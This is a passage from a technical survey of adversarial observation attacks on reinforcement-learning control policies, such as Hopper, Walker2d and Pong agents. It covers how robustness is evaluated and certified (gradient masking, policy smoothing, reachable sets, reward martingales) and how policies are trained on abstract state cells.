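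The first argument of $Q$ remains the true state $s$ because the environment responds to the true state. An earlier version by Pattanaik and colleagues took the gradient with the false observation in both arguments, and Zhang and colleagues (2020) found the corrected form more successful. The attack still depends on a good estimate of $Q$, but PPO trains only an estimate of $V(s)$, so evaluators of PPO policies often minimize $V(\hat s)$ instead. This finds an observation that resembles a bad state but may not cause a bad action. For example, if an upright robot falsely observes that it is about to fall, it may take a corrective step that does it no harm.

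The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no value estimate. It makes the action probabilities under the false observation as different as possible from the true ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, this amounts to

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr).$$

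At the starting point $\hat s=s$, the difference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and plain gradient steps don't move. MAD therefore adds a little random noise to each step, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found a scaling error in the original code for these noisy steps, which Zhang and colleagues also used in training. Later codebases had copied the error. At very small budgets it nearly removes the noise, so the search stays at its starting point. A sensible precaution is to run any attack code on an undefended policy first and check whether it does the damage others have reported.

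Robust Sarsa (RS) improves the critic attack by training a new value estimate solely for the attack. The evaluator runs the finished policy, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits $Q$ to satisfy the Bellman equation along those trajectories. A penalty keeps $Q$ from changing much when the action changes slightly. Without it, the estimate can contain spurious dips that misdirect the attack. The critic attack then uses the new $Q$. On an ordinary policy for the hopping robot Hopper, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured a return under attack of 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On Humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the penalty, with a return of 716 compared with 1,036, so trying both is worthwhile.

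### Attacks that plan ahead

Even a perfect critic attack can miss the worst case, because $Q^\pi$ is the expected return if nobody interferes after the current step, and a real adversary keeps interfering. For example, a robot at a fork might have $Q^\pi$ values of 10 for the main road, 9 for a cliff path and 5 for a dead end. The cliff path's value is high because the robot walks it safely when its observations are correct. The critic attack sends the robot into the dead end, but a planning adversary does more damage by sending it along the cliff path, where one more false observation lowers its return by 100.

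SA-RL, the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues (2021), finds such plans by reinforcement learning. From the adversary's side, the fixed policy and the environment together form one ordinary Markov decision process. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The adversary, a second neural network, receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The program clips $s+\Delta$ to the permitted box and shows the result to the policy.
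3. The policy acts, the environment moves on, and the adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward.
4. An algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary to collect more of this reward.

The best possible adversary in this process is the worst case for the policy. A trained network only approximates it, so Zhang and colleagues (2021) put "optimal" in quotation marks. SA-RL doesn't need the policy's gradients, but it has to choose a value for every component of the observation, and images have too many. In the Pong experiment with a budget of 0.0002, the policy still scored 20 under the SA-RL attack.

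PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the method that brought the Pong score down to −21, divides the work. A learned "director" looks at the true state and decides how the policy's action should change. An "actor", here a search procedure and not a trained network, then looks for the permitted observation that changes the action that way. If the policy picks from a list of actions, the director names one and the actor tries to lift its score above all others. If actions are real numbers, the director outputs a target action $\hat a$ and the actor solves

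$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert \pi(\hat s)-\hat a\rVert .$$

The director learns from the negative reward, as in SA-RL, but it chooses far fewer values. For Ant, a four-legged robot, it chooses 8 joint torques instead of 111 sensor errors.

For stochastic policies, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget permits. Sun and colleagues prove that, in finite decision processes, some worst-case adversary shifts them to this limit in every state, so always doing so does not weaken the strongest attack. An optimal director paired with an actor that searches exactly is therefore a worst-case adversary. In practice the actor searches by taking gradient steps, so PA-AD needs the policy's weights and can fail when gradient-based search fails.

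### Six attacks on the same policies

Li and colleagues ran all six attacks on policies they had trained with ordinary PPO (*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*). The attack budgets apply to normalized observations.

| Task (budget) | Natural return | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
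| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The row for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, shows that testing with only a few attacks can badly overstate robustness. Noise reduces the policy's return by 0.7%, the critic attack by 1.7% and MAD by 3.3%, but PA-AD reduces it by 93% with the same budget. MAD probably fails here because it searches for the largest change in action, and the gait can absorb many large changes. PA-AD learns which changes make the robot fall.

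On Ant, noise lowers the return by 1%, while PA-AD lowers it to far below zero, which is worse than if the robot had stopped. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that RS made the robots stop in Ant and HalfCheetah, while SA-RL made them move backwards.

No single attack is strongest on every task. SA-RL is strongest on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD is strongest on Walker2d and Ant. Without SA-RL, the lowest return measured on Hopper would have been 756, almost ten times the 79 measured with it. The ranking can also change between policies for the same task, so an evaluator can't know beforehand which attack to leave out. When Sun and colleagues attacked another ordinary Hopper policy with the same budget, PA-AD reduced its return to 160 and SA-RL reduced it to 636.

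### When the gradient gives no direction

Some defences defeat gradient attacks without making the policy safer, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a Mountain Car policy rounds the observed velocity to the nearest 0.01 before passing it to the network. A tiny change in velocity almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD, the critic attack and RS then leave the observation unchanged, so the return under attack equals the natural return. Yet at a velocity of 0.0049, an error of 0.0002 moves the rounded value from 0 to 0.01 and may change the action. Zhang and colleagues (2020) list gradient masking among the reasons critic attacks fail.

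Some policies receive boxes of states, as in the method of Jin and colleagues. Sorting a state into a box is a form of rounding, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack through that step would make any such policy look perfectly robust, even if it isn't. PA-AD has the same problem if its actor relies on gradients.

SA-RL still works because it learns from rewards alone. Snooping also works because it attacks a smooth imitation of the policy. With boxes, an attacker can also solve a single decision exactly by trying the action for each box that the permitted observations touch. If the budget is less than half the width of a box, those observations touch at most two boxes along each dimension, or four boxes in total in Mountain Car. This maximum doubles with every added dimension, so for Walker2d, with 17 components, the number of boxes could reach 131,072 at every step.

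A milder problem arises when the gradient is nonzero but the search stops too early. Running more steps can reveal this. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked their most robust Atari policies with 50 steps of PGD instead of 10, and the returns fell no further. This is evidence against an unfinished search but not against masking, because extra steps don't help the attack when the gradient is zero.

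An evaluator should suspect gradient masking when a gradient attack hardly beats random noise, or when the attacked return doesn't fall as the budget grows. The first sign isn't conclusive, since MAD hardly beat noise on the undefended Walker2d policy, where PA-AD's gradient steps worked well. Andam and colleagues report an example of the second on HalfCheetah, for a policy trained on worst-case bounds with a method called RADIAL. Under RS, the policy earned 4,035 at a budget of 0.05 and 4,028 at 0.15. Either masking or real robustness could explain these returns, but robustness is the better explanation because the policy still earned 4,037 at the larger budget against the strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers, which use no gradients.

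### Fitting the attacker to the policy

An attack that ruins an undefended policy may fail against a defended one only because nobody adjusted the attack. Using a perturbation budget of 0.15, Sun and colleagues attacked two Ant policies that earlier work had trained for robustness. The first, trained to keep its actions steady under perturbation, earned 2,511 under SA-RL, until then the strongest known attack. The second, trained against a learned attacker of the SA-RL type, earned 3,765. PA-AD, which searches differently within the same budget, reduced the returns to −1,296 and 220.

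An attack has to be tuned again for each policy. Learned attackers have settings, such as learning rates, that determine whether training finds a strong adversary. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, and found that the strongest 5% of combinations overlapped little between defences. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one defence and reuses the settings on another will therefore tend to overestimate the second defence's robustness.

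The remedy is to search widely for attacks on every policy tested. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 30 settings for RS and 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries per policy. They also matched the attacker's design to the defence by giving the adversary a memory when the policy had a memory of past observations. Andam and colleagues used up to 2,328 learned attackers per policy. This took about 8,300 processor-hours per task for six methods, which few groups will repeat for every experiment. Testing a random sample of the settings takes less computation. In one test with RS, samples of 7 to 56 settings never beat the full grid of 144, though the larger samples came close. A small sample can therefore identify fragile policies early, with the full search kept for the final candidates.

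The average return over many attackers is a poor measure of robustness, because an adversary needs only one that works. When Andam and colleagues compared five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers, a policy that some attackers ruined completely had both the highest mean and the highest median return. Ranking by the minimum return avoids this mistake. A less extreme alternative is the conditional value at risk, the average return over the share $\alpha$ of attackers that hurt the policy most. With 432 attackers and $\alpha=0.05$, it averages roughly the 22 lowest returns. The ranking can depend on $\alpha$; on Walker2d, one method did best for $\alpha$ up to 0.02 and another for larger values.

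### Seeds, episodes and lucky minima

Running the same reinforcement learning program with different random seeds produces different policies, which can differ in robustness as much as in skill. The "±" in most tables doesn't measure this variation between training runs, because it is usually the standard deviation over 50 episodes of a single policy.

Policies trained in the same setting can differ widely in robustness. At a budget of 0.075, random noise reduced the return of the ordinary Hopper policy in Zhang and colleagues (2021) by a third, from 3,167 to 2,101, while the one in the table above lost 5%. Comparing two training methods with one policy each could easily measure only this chance variation. Li and colleagues therefore trained 17 policies per method and reported the median, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 21. Zhang and colleagues ranked the policies using attacks that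 need less computation and ran SA-RL only on the median one. This saves a lot of computation, but the median policy under weak attacks may not be the median under a strong one. A median also leaves out the spread, so the box plots in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, drawn from at least 15 policies per method, are more informative.

Reward also varies between episodes. Under SA-RL, the Walker2d policy in the table earned 719 on average with a standard deviation of 1,079, so the average doesn't describe a typical episode. Percentiles, or the share of episodes in which the robot falls, would be useful to report too.

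Finally, taking the minimum over many attackers introduces an error that makes a policy look less robust than it is. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of about 71, and the lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 190 points below the true value by chance alone. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, the number Andam and colleagues used, the gap shrinks to about 45. A solution that needs fewer episodes is to pick the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and report its result on a fresh set.

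## Measuring robustness by proof

An attack gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return, and a proof can give a lower bound. If the strongest known attack reduces the return to 300 and a proof guarantees at least 250, the true worst case is between 250 and 300. A wide gap can mean that the attack was weak or that the proven bound was loose.

Most proofs cover a single decision, because such proofs need no model of the environment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the tools for these step-wise proofs the most mature in the field. Proofs about whole trajectories are more informative about how the agent will perform, but the computation they require grows quickly with the length of the trajectory and the number of state variables.

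### Certifying a single decision

A step-wise verification problem consists of the network, a set of possible observations, and a set of forbidden outputs. The observations are usually the box $B(s)$ around a state $s$. If the forbidden outputs are all actions other than $\pi(s)$, a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the action. A weaker property forbids only dangerous actions. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot facing an obstacle may turn left or right, and the verifier has to show that sensor noise never makes it drive forward. For a policy with real-valued actions, the proof bounds the action, for example by showing that the force stays between 0.5 and 0.7.

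An exact solver turns the network and the forbidden outputs into logical constraints and searches for an observation that satisfies them all. It either finds one, which is a working attack, or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of non-linear units. Faster verifiers compute bounds on the network's outputs over the box. If the bounds rule out every forbidden output, the proof succeeds. If not, the verifier splits the box and computes bounds for each part. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare, the bound-based tools scaled better than the exact solvers.

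The action certification rate is the share of time steps at which the verifier proves that the action can't change:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(\varepsilon)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{the verifier proves } \pi(\hat s)=\pi(s_t)\text{ for all }\hat s\in B(s_t)\bigr].$$

A policy proven robust at 190 of 200 steps has a rate of 95%. *CROP* uses nearly the same measure under the name "certified ratio". An inconclusive check counts as a failure, so the rate can understate robustness, and comparing two policies is fair only with the same verifier. The rate also doesn't measure how good the actions are, so a Mountain Car policy that always pushes right scores 100% even though it never leaves the valley.

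Some tools go further and map the whole region in which a policy picks a forbidden action, which shows developers where to retrain. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. According to Marzari and colleagues, an approximate method called PREMAP covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On a harder aircraft task, Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 79%.

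*CROP* certifies decisions without looking inside the network. It replaces each Q-value with its average $\tilde Q$ over many copies of the observation, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy takes the action with the highest average. Suppose all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best and second-best actions. Then no perturbation of size up to

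$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

changes the action. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Size here means the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

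Small gaps between Q-values make this radius tiny. Suppose the values in Mountain Car range from −200 to 0 and the two averages are −59.6 and −60.0. The fractions in the formula are then 0.702 and 0.700, and the radius is about $0.003\,\sigma$. The averages also have to be estimated by sampling. Under the bound on sampling error that *CROP* uses, confirming which action is better, with 95% confidence in each average, would take about 1.5 million noisy copies of that one state.

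*CROP* compared policies from nine training methods. On the Atari game Freeway, the RADIAL policy had the largest radii at every noise level. On Pong, a policy trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues did best, and every policy's radius rose and fell periodically during play. Freeway policies could tolerate noise of $\sigma=1.0$, while suitable values for Pong were between 0.01 and 0.03.

### From certified steps to certified episodes

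Proving at every state of an episode that the action can't change also guarantees the episode's return, as with the Pong policy of Zhang and colleagues. This is because, in a deterministic environment, the same first action leads to the same second state, and so on to the end.

If even one step lacks a proof, the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the episode. With a certification rate of 99% over 200 steps, an attacker may be able to force a different action at the two uncertified steps, and from then on the agent visits states that the verifier never checked. The agent also reaches unchecked states if it starts somewhere else or the environment is random, since the proofs cover only the sampled states.

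Certificates for a range of actions fail in another way, because permitted deviations add up. Suppose each certificate keeps the action close enough to the intended one that the next state is off by at most 0.01. Suppose also that the policy and the environment together enlarge any existing deviation by 10% per step. After 50 steps the deviation can reach

$$0.01\cdot\frac{1.1^{50}-1}{0.1}\approx 11.6,$$

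although all 50 certificates are correct.

Policies with memory are also harder to verify, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem. False observations from earlier steps remain in the network's internal state, so a proof about the current observation has to cover every internal state an attacker could have produced. Nobody has a good way to describe that set without including impossible states.

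For deterministic environments with a short list of actions, *CROP* uses search to compute a guaranteed return from a given starting state. It extends the radius formula to find every action that an attacker could force in a state, follows each action to the next state, and repeats the calculation there. The lowest return on any branch is the guaranteed return. The number of branches can double at every vulnerable step, so 20 such steps can produce about a million trajectories, although pruning and stored results reduce the work. Over a wide range of budgets, the guaranteed return equalled the return under a PGD attack, so neither the proof nor the attack could have been any stronger. On Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small budgets and little smoothing noise.

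### Reachable sets

With equations for the dynamics, a verifier can follow all possible states at once instead of separate trajectories. It starts from a box that contains every starting state and repeats four steps:

1. Enlarge the box by $\varepsilon$ on each side to include every observation the attacker could present.
2. Bound the actions the policy can take on those observations.
3. Apply the dynamics to the original box and those actions, and enclose the results in a new box.
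4. Check whether the new box contains an unsafe state.

If the check passes for $T$ steps, no attack within the budget can make the agent reach an unsafe state in that time. This closed-loop certificate holds for every starting state in the first box.

The boxes can grow even when the real states stay close together. Suppose Mountain Car has no attacker and the policy always coasts. The cars start at rest near the valley floor, within a range of positions 0.01 wide. Gravity there changes a car's velocity at each step by about 0.0075 times its distance from the lowest point, always towards that point. The real cars swing back and forth together and remain within about 0.01 of each other. But if the verifier tracks only the widths of the position and velocity ranges, it has to compute

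$$w_v\leftarrow w_v+0.0075\,w_x,\qquad w_x\leftarrow w_x+w_v.$$

After 50 steps the computed range of positions is 0.40 wide, forty times too large. Gravity pulls hardest to the left on the cars furthest to the right, but the box does not record this, so the calculation combines the rightmost position with the fastest motion to the right.

Splitting the starting range into ten parts would reduce the final width of each box to about 0.04, but with $d$ state variables, ten parts per variable make $10^d$ boxes. Marzari and colleagues describe a method by Everett and colleagues that uses linear approximations of the closed loop, which can preserve some of the relations that boxes lose. The excess still grows with the number of steps. The survey found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods, so it is hard to compare how much computation they need.

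Barrier functions, a tool from control theory, can prove safety over long or unlimited horizons. In one common form, the function is positive on all unsafe states and non-positive on all initial states, and no step of the system can change it from non-positive to positive. A system that starts in an initial state therefore never reaches an unsafe one, no matter how many steps it takes. If the barrier function is a neural network, a verifier has to prove that it has these properties over the whole relevant state space.

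### Guaranteed returns from added noise

Randomised smoothing needs no equations at all. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise is much larger than a small perturbation and partly hides it, so an attack can change the probabilities of different outcomes only to a limited extent. If the noisy policy reaches some goal with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack it reaches the goal with probability at least

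$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

$B$ limits the $\ell_2$ norm of all the perturbations in an episode taken together. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or use it all at one decisive moment.

The attacker may also react to what the agent does, which proofs for image classifiers don't allow for. This complicates the proof because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it received, and the attacker can use that in later steps. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show that the worst case for the bound is an attacker who uses the whole budget on one component of the first observation. Comparing two normal distributions whose centres are $B$ apart then gives the formula. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the attacker achieves exactly this probability in one specially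 built one-step game.

Here is the calculation for an invented Mountain Car policy. Its two observation components are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, $\sigma$ is 0.2, and success means reaching the flag within 999 steps. In 10,000 episodes with noise but no attacker, the car succeeds 9,800 times.

The observed success rate is 0.98, but the true rate could be lower. A standard inequality gives the margin for 95% confidence as

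$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\cdot 10{,}000}}\approx 0.0136,$$

so $p=0.9664$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p)=1.83$. For a total budget of 0.2, $B/\sigma$ is 1, and the guaranteed success rate is $\Phi(0.83)=0.797$. Other budgets give:

| Total budget $B$ | $B/\sigma$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 90.8% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 43.3% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 12.1% |

The 95% means there is at most a 5% chance that luck in sampling the 10,000 episodes made the calculated guarantee wrong. Even if all the episodes had succeeded, the guarantee would drop below 50% at a budget of about $2.2\,\sigma$ (or $3.4\,\sigma$ with an exact binomial calculation).

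These total budgets are much smaller than they seem when compared with the per-step budgets in attack experiments. An attacker who changes both components by $\varepsilon$ at each of 999 steps uses a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\cdot 999}\approx 44.7\,\varepsilon$. A total of 0.2 therefore allows only 0.0045 per component per step. A per-step budget of 0.1 would need a total of 4.5, for which the guarantee is practically zero. The problem is worse for images, where changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one brightness level for 250 steps takes a total of about 5.2. Noise of that size would obscure a picture whose brightness runs from 0 to 1.

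For returns with more than two possible values, the same formula applies to the probability of exceeding each value. Suppose the return is 0, 100 or 200, and sampling shows that it is at least 100 with probability 0.966 and 200 with probability 0.5. With $B/\sigma=0.5$, an attack can lower these probabilities to no less than 0.908 and 0.309. The expected return under attack is then at least $100\cdot0.908+100\cdot0.309\approx122$, compared with 147 without an attack. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) give this sum for any number of sampled returns and also train policies to increase the guarantee.

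Kumar and colleagues computed guarantees for CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a one-point version of Pong, with 10,000 episodes each and 95% confidence. A Mountain Car episode took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, so one guarantee took about 2 to 2.5 hours. The guarantees were useful in practice on CartPole and one-point Pong, where the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than the measured return of an ordinary policy under attack. The guarantee had no practical value on a full game of Pong, which runs to 21 points. The proof assumes a worst case in which one perturbation can spoil all later rewards, but each point in Pong is nearly a fresh start. An attacker needs a larger total budget to spoil more points, but the policy can't tolerate correspondingly more noise.

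The certificate applies only to the policy with the noise added, so anyone who uses the policy has to keep adding the noise and accept any resulting loss in natural return. Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the guarantee allows. The guarantee may have been loose, or the attacks may have been weak because an attacker can't predict the noise the policy will draw. Kumar and colleagues leave this question open.

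*CROP* also bounds returns by smoothing whole trajectories, with a budget $\varepsilon$ for the $\ell_2$ norm at each step. Over $H$ steps the total is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. Its bound on the expected return subtracts

$$(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}$$

from the average return with noise, where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. This is simple but loose. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $H=200$, $\sigma=0.2$ and the same 96.6% success rate, it guarantees 40%, while the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 87%. *CROP*'s bound on percentiles is much tighter. In this example, the median return under attack is at least the 24th percentile of the returns without one.

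In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object that *CROP* covers only attackers who don't react to the agent. Their method bounds how far an attacker can shift the probabilities of whole trajectories, then finds the lowest average return that any shift within the bound could produce. They find this minimum by solving a convex optimization problem with only two unknowns, using a sample of noisy returns. The method also handles budgets on the sum of absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm) and attacks that replace some of the agent's actions.

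### When the average hides rare disasters

A good expected return is compatible with an occasional catastrophe. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore extend *ReCePS* to the exponential utility of the return $R$:

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr]\approx \mathbb E[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R],\qquad \beta<0.$$

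The more negative $\beta$ is, the more the utility penalizes variation. Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 in 95% of episodes and −1 in the rest. Both average 0.9. With $\beta=-0.6$, the first has a utility of 0.9 and the second has a utility of 0.82.

The result is a lower bound, at 99% confidence, on this utility for a smoothed policy under a total budget $\epsilon$. For $\ell_1$ budgets, the calculation assumes that an attack can change the probability of any set of trajectories by at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$. The derivation considers only perturbations of the first observation, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies that this particular limit also holds for attackers who act throughout the episode.

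The limit also shows where the bounds stop being informative. The experiments on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, used $\sigma = 0.05$ and budgets up to 1. An attack can shift probabilities by at most 0.38 at a budget of 0.05, but by up to 0.95 at a budget of 0.2. At larger budgets, the bound describes little more than the worst outcome that noise alone could produce.

Policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher guarantees than policies trained for the average return. On Lunar Lander with risk-neutral evaluation, the guarantee improved as the training $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A machine-replacement task suggests a reason, since risk-averse policies there repaired the machine earlier, and a slightly wrong reading of its wear therefore changed the decision less often. Extreme caution, however, led to needless repairs.

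### Reward martingales

If the perturbations are random sensor errors, a worst-case bound is needlessly pessimistic. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, assume noise with a known distribution and deterministic dynamics with known equations. They look for a function $h$ that estimates the return still to come from each state. To give a lower bound, $h$ must never exceed the expected reward of the next step plus the expected value of $h$ in the next state:

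$$h(s)\le r+\mathbb E_{\delta}\bigl[h\bigl(f(s,\pi(s+\delta))\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\delta$ is the random error in the observation, $f$ gives the next state and $r$ is the reward. If $h$ is at most $K'$ in all final states, the expected return from $s_0$ is at least $h(s_0)-K'$. If the inequality is reversed and $h$ is at least $K$ in all final states, the expected return is at most $h(s_0)-K$.

Suppose an agent is $n$ steps from its goal and pays 1 per step. Because of noise, it moves forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. Try $h(n)=-1.2n$, which is 0 at the goal. The right-hand side is

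$$-1-0.9\cdot1.2(n-1)-0.1\cdot1.2n=-1.2n+0.08,$$

which is larger than $h(n)$, so the condition holds. From nine steps away, the expected return is at least −10.8. The function $h(n)=-n$ passes the reversed test and gives an upper bound of −9. The true value is −10.

For real control tasks, $h$ is a neural network. The program trains it on a grid of states and checks a stricter version of the condition at each grid point, with a safety margin for the states in between. When the check fails, the program adds the failing states to the training set, refines the grid and tries again. The stricter condition uses the highest or lowest possible reward at every step, which loosens the bounds unless every step gives the same reward, as in CartPole.

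The method also bounds the chance of an unusually low return. If the probability of a long episode falls exponentially with its length, then for values of $c$ below the guaranteed average, the probability of a return below $c$ is at most $\alpha+\beta e^{-\gamma c^2}$, where the constants depend on the system and on $h$. In tests on CartPole and a two-dimensional control task called B1, the bounds on the average closely enclosed the results of 200 simulated episodes per starting state.

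Zhi and colleagues tested policies trained on exact states and policies trained on cells, the boxes of neighbouring states that Jin and colleagues use. For a policy on cells, the program can calculate the probability that noise moves the observation into each cell and sum over the resulting next states, instead of bounding the average. Finding and checking $h$ took 3% to 35% less time for these policies than for those trained on exact states. The calculation may not account for the whole reduction, because the policies themselves also differed. The theory also assumes that a small change in the state changes the action only slightly. Policies that choose from a list of actions or act on cells don't strictly satisfy this, because their actions can change abruptly.

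### Choosing a method

| Method | What it requires | Perturbations | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise verification | The network | Worst case at one step | The action stays the same, or is never a forbidden one |
| *CROP*'s search | A deterministic simulator | Worst case at every step | A minimum return from one starting state |
| Reachable sets | Equations for the dynamics | Worst case at every step | No unsafe state within a fixed time |
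| Policy smoothing | Many episodes with added noise | Worst case within a total budget | A minimum success rate or expected return, with a confidence level |
| Reward martingales | Equations and the noise distribution | Random | Bounds on the expected return and on extreme returns |

When the dynamics are unknown, the choice is between step-wise verification and smoothing. Smoothing suits short tasks in which the policy tolerates a lot of noise and the attacker can interfere only a few times. If the attacker slightly alters every observation, a step-wise verifier is usually more informative, even though its guarantee doesn't cover the return.

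When the dynamics are known, reachable sets are the right tool for proving safety over short horizons, and barrier functions over long ones. These proofs apply to the real system only if the equations describe it accurately, so a developer should account for friction, delays and other modelling errors in the set of possible next states. Reward martingales are better for ordinary sensor noise, but they don't protect against an attacker, who would choose the errors that are rare under the assumed distribution. If occasional disasters matter more than the average outcome, the martingales' tail bounds help with random noise, and the exponential utility helps with attacks.

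Several of these calculations become easier when the policy has only finitely many inputs, because a verifier can then check them one by one.

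## Training a policy on abstract states

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained policies on cells, which are boxes of neighbouring states. Jin and colleagues (2022) then built *Trainify* on the same idea, adding a loop that splits cells when verification fails. Both papers call the cells abstract states.

### From a state to a cell

Suppose component $i$ of the state lies between $L_i$ and $U_i$. The developer chooses a cell width $d_i$ and cuts the range into $(U_i-L_i)/d_i$ equal intervals. A cell consists of one interval for each component. The interval that contains the value $x_i$ has the bounds

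$$l_i=L_i+d_i\left\lfloor\frac{x_i-L_i}{d_i}\right\rfloor,\qquad u_i=l_i+d_i,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number.

Suppose a car in Mountain Car is at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, and each cell is 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 wide in velocity. Positions start at −1.2, and $(0.19+1.2)/0.2=6.95$ rounds down to 6, so the cell's position bounds are $-1.2+6\cdot0.2=0$ and 0.2. The velocity grid starts at −0.08, just below the lowest possible value, and $(0.01+0.08)/0.02=4.5$ rounds down to 4, so the velocity bounds are 0 and 0.02. The state $(0.19, 0.01)$ therefore belongs to the cell $([0, 0.2], [0, 0.02])$. If the velocity grid started at −0.07 instead, it would have lines at −0.01 and 0.01, and cars moving slowly left would share a cell with cars moving slowly right.

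*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) includes each interval's lower bound but not its upper bound, so a state on a grid line belongs to exactly one cell. The paper uses a separate rounding formula for the upper bound, which can give wrong results in a program. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.3/0.1 comes out slightly below 3, so with cells 0.1 wide, the state 0.3 gets a lower bound of 0.2 but an upper bound of 0.4, and no such cell exists. Adding the cell width to the lower bound, as above, avoids the problem.

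Some state components, such as the velocities in CartPole, have no natural limits. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) keeps the number of cells finite by putting everything outside a bounded region into one overflow cell.

The rounding formula works only while all cells have the same size. *Trainify* splits some of them, so it uses an R-tree, an index for rectangles, to find the cell that contains a state. Each cell is a rectangle at the bottom of the tree, and each rectangle higher up is the smallest one that encloses its children. A search starts at the top and follows only the rectangles that contain the state. In an example with 20 cells, Jin and colleagues (2022) put two large rectangles at the top, two or three smaller ones inside each, and four cells inside each of those. A lookup checks at most nine rectangles instead of 20, and the difference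 grows with the number of cells. After a split, the program replaces the old rectangle with the new ones.

### The network and the training loop

The network receives the two bounds of every interval, so a state with $n$ components needs $2n$ inputs. For the car above, the four inputs are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. The rest of the network stays the same. On an even grid, the upper bound adds no information because it is always the lower bound plus a constant. When cells differ in size, the two bounds also give the cell's size.

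With DQN, training proceeds as follows:

1. Reset the environment and map the exact starting state $s$ to its cell $c$.
2. Feed the bounds of $c$ to the network and take the action $a$ with the highest Q-value or, occasionally, a random action to explore.
3. Apply $a$ to the exact state $s$. The environment returns a reward $r$ and the next exact state $s'$.
4. Map $s'$ to its cell $c'$ and store $(c,a,r,c')$ in a buffer of past steps.
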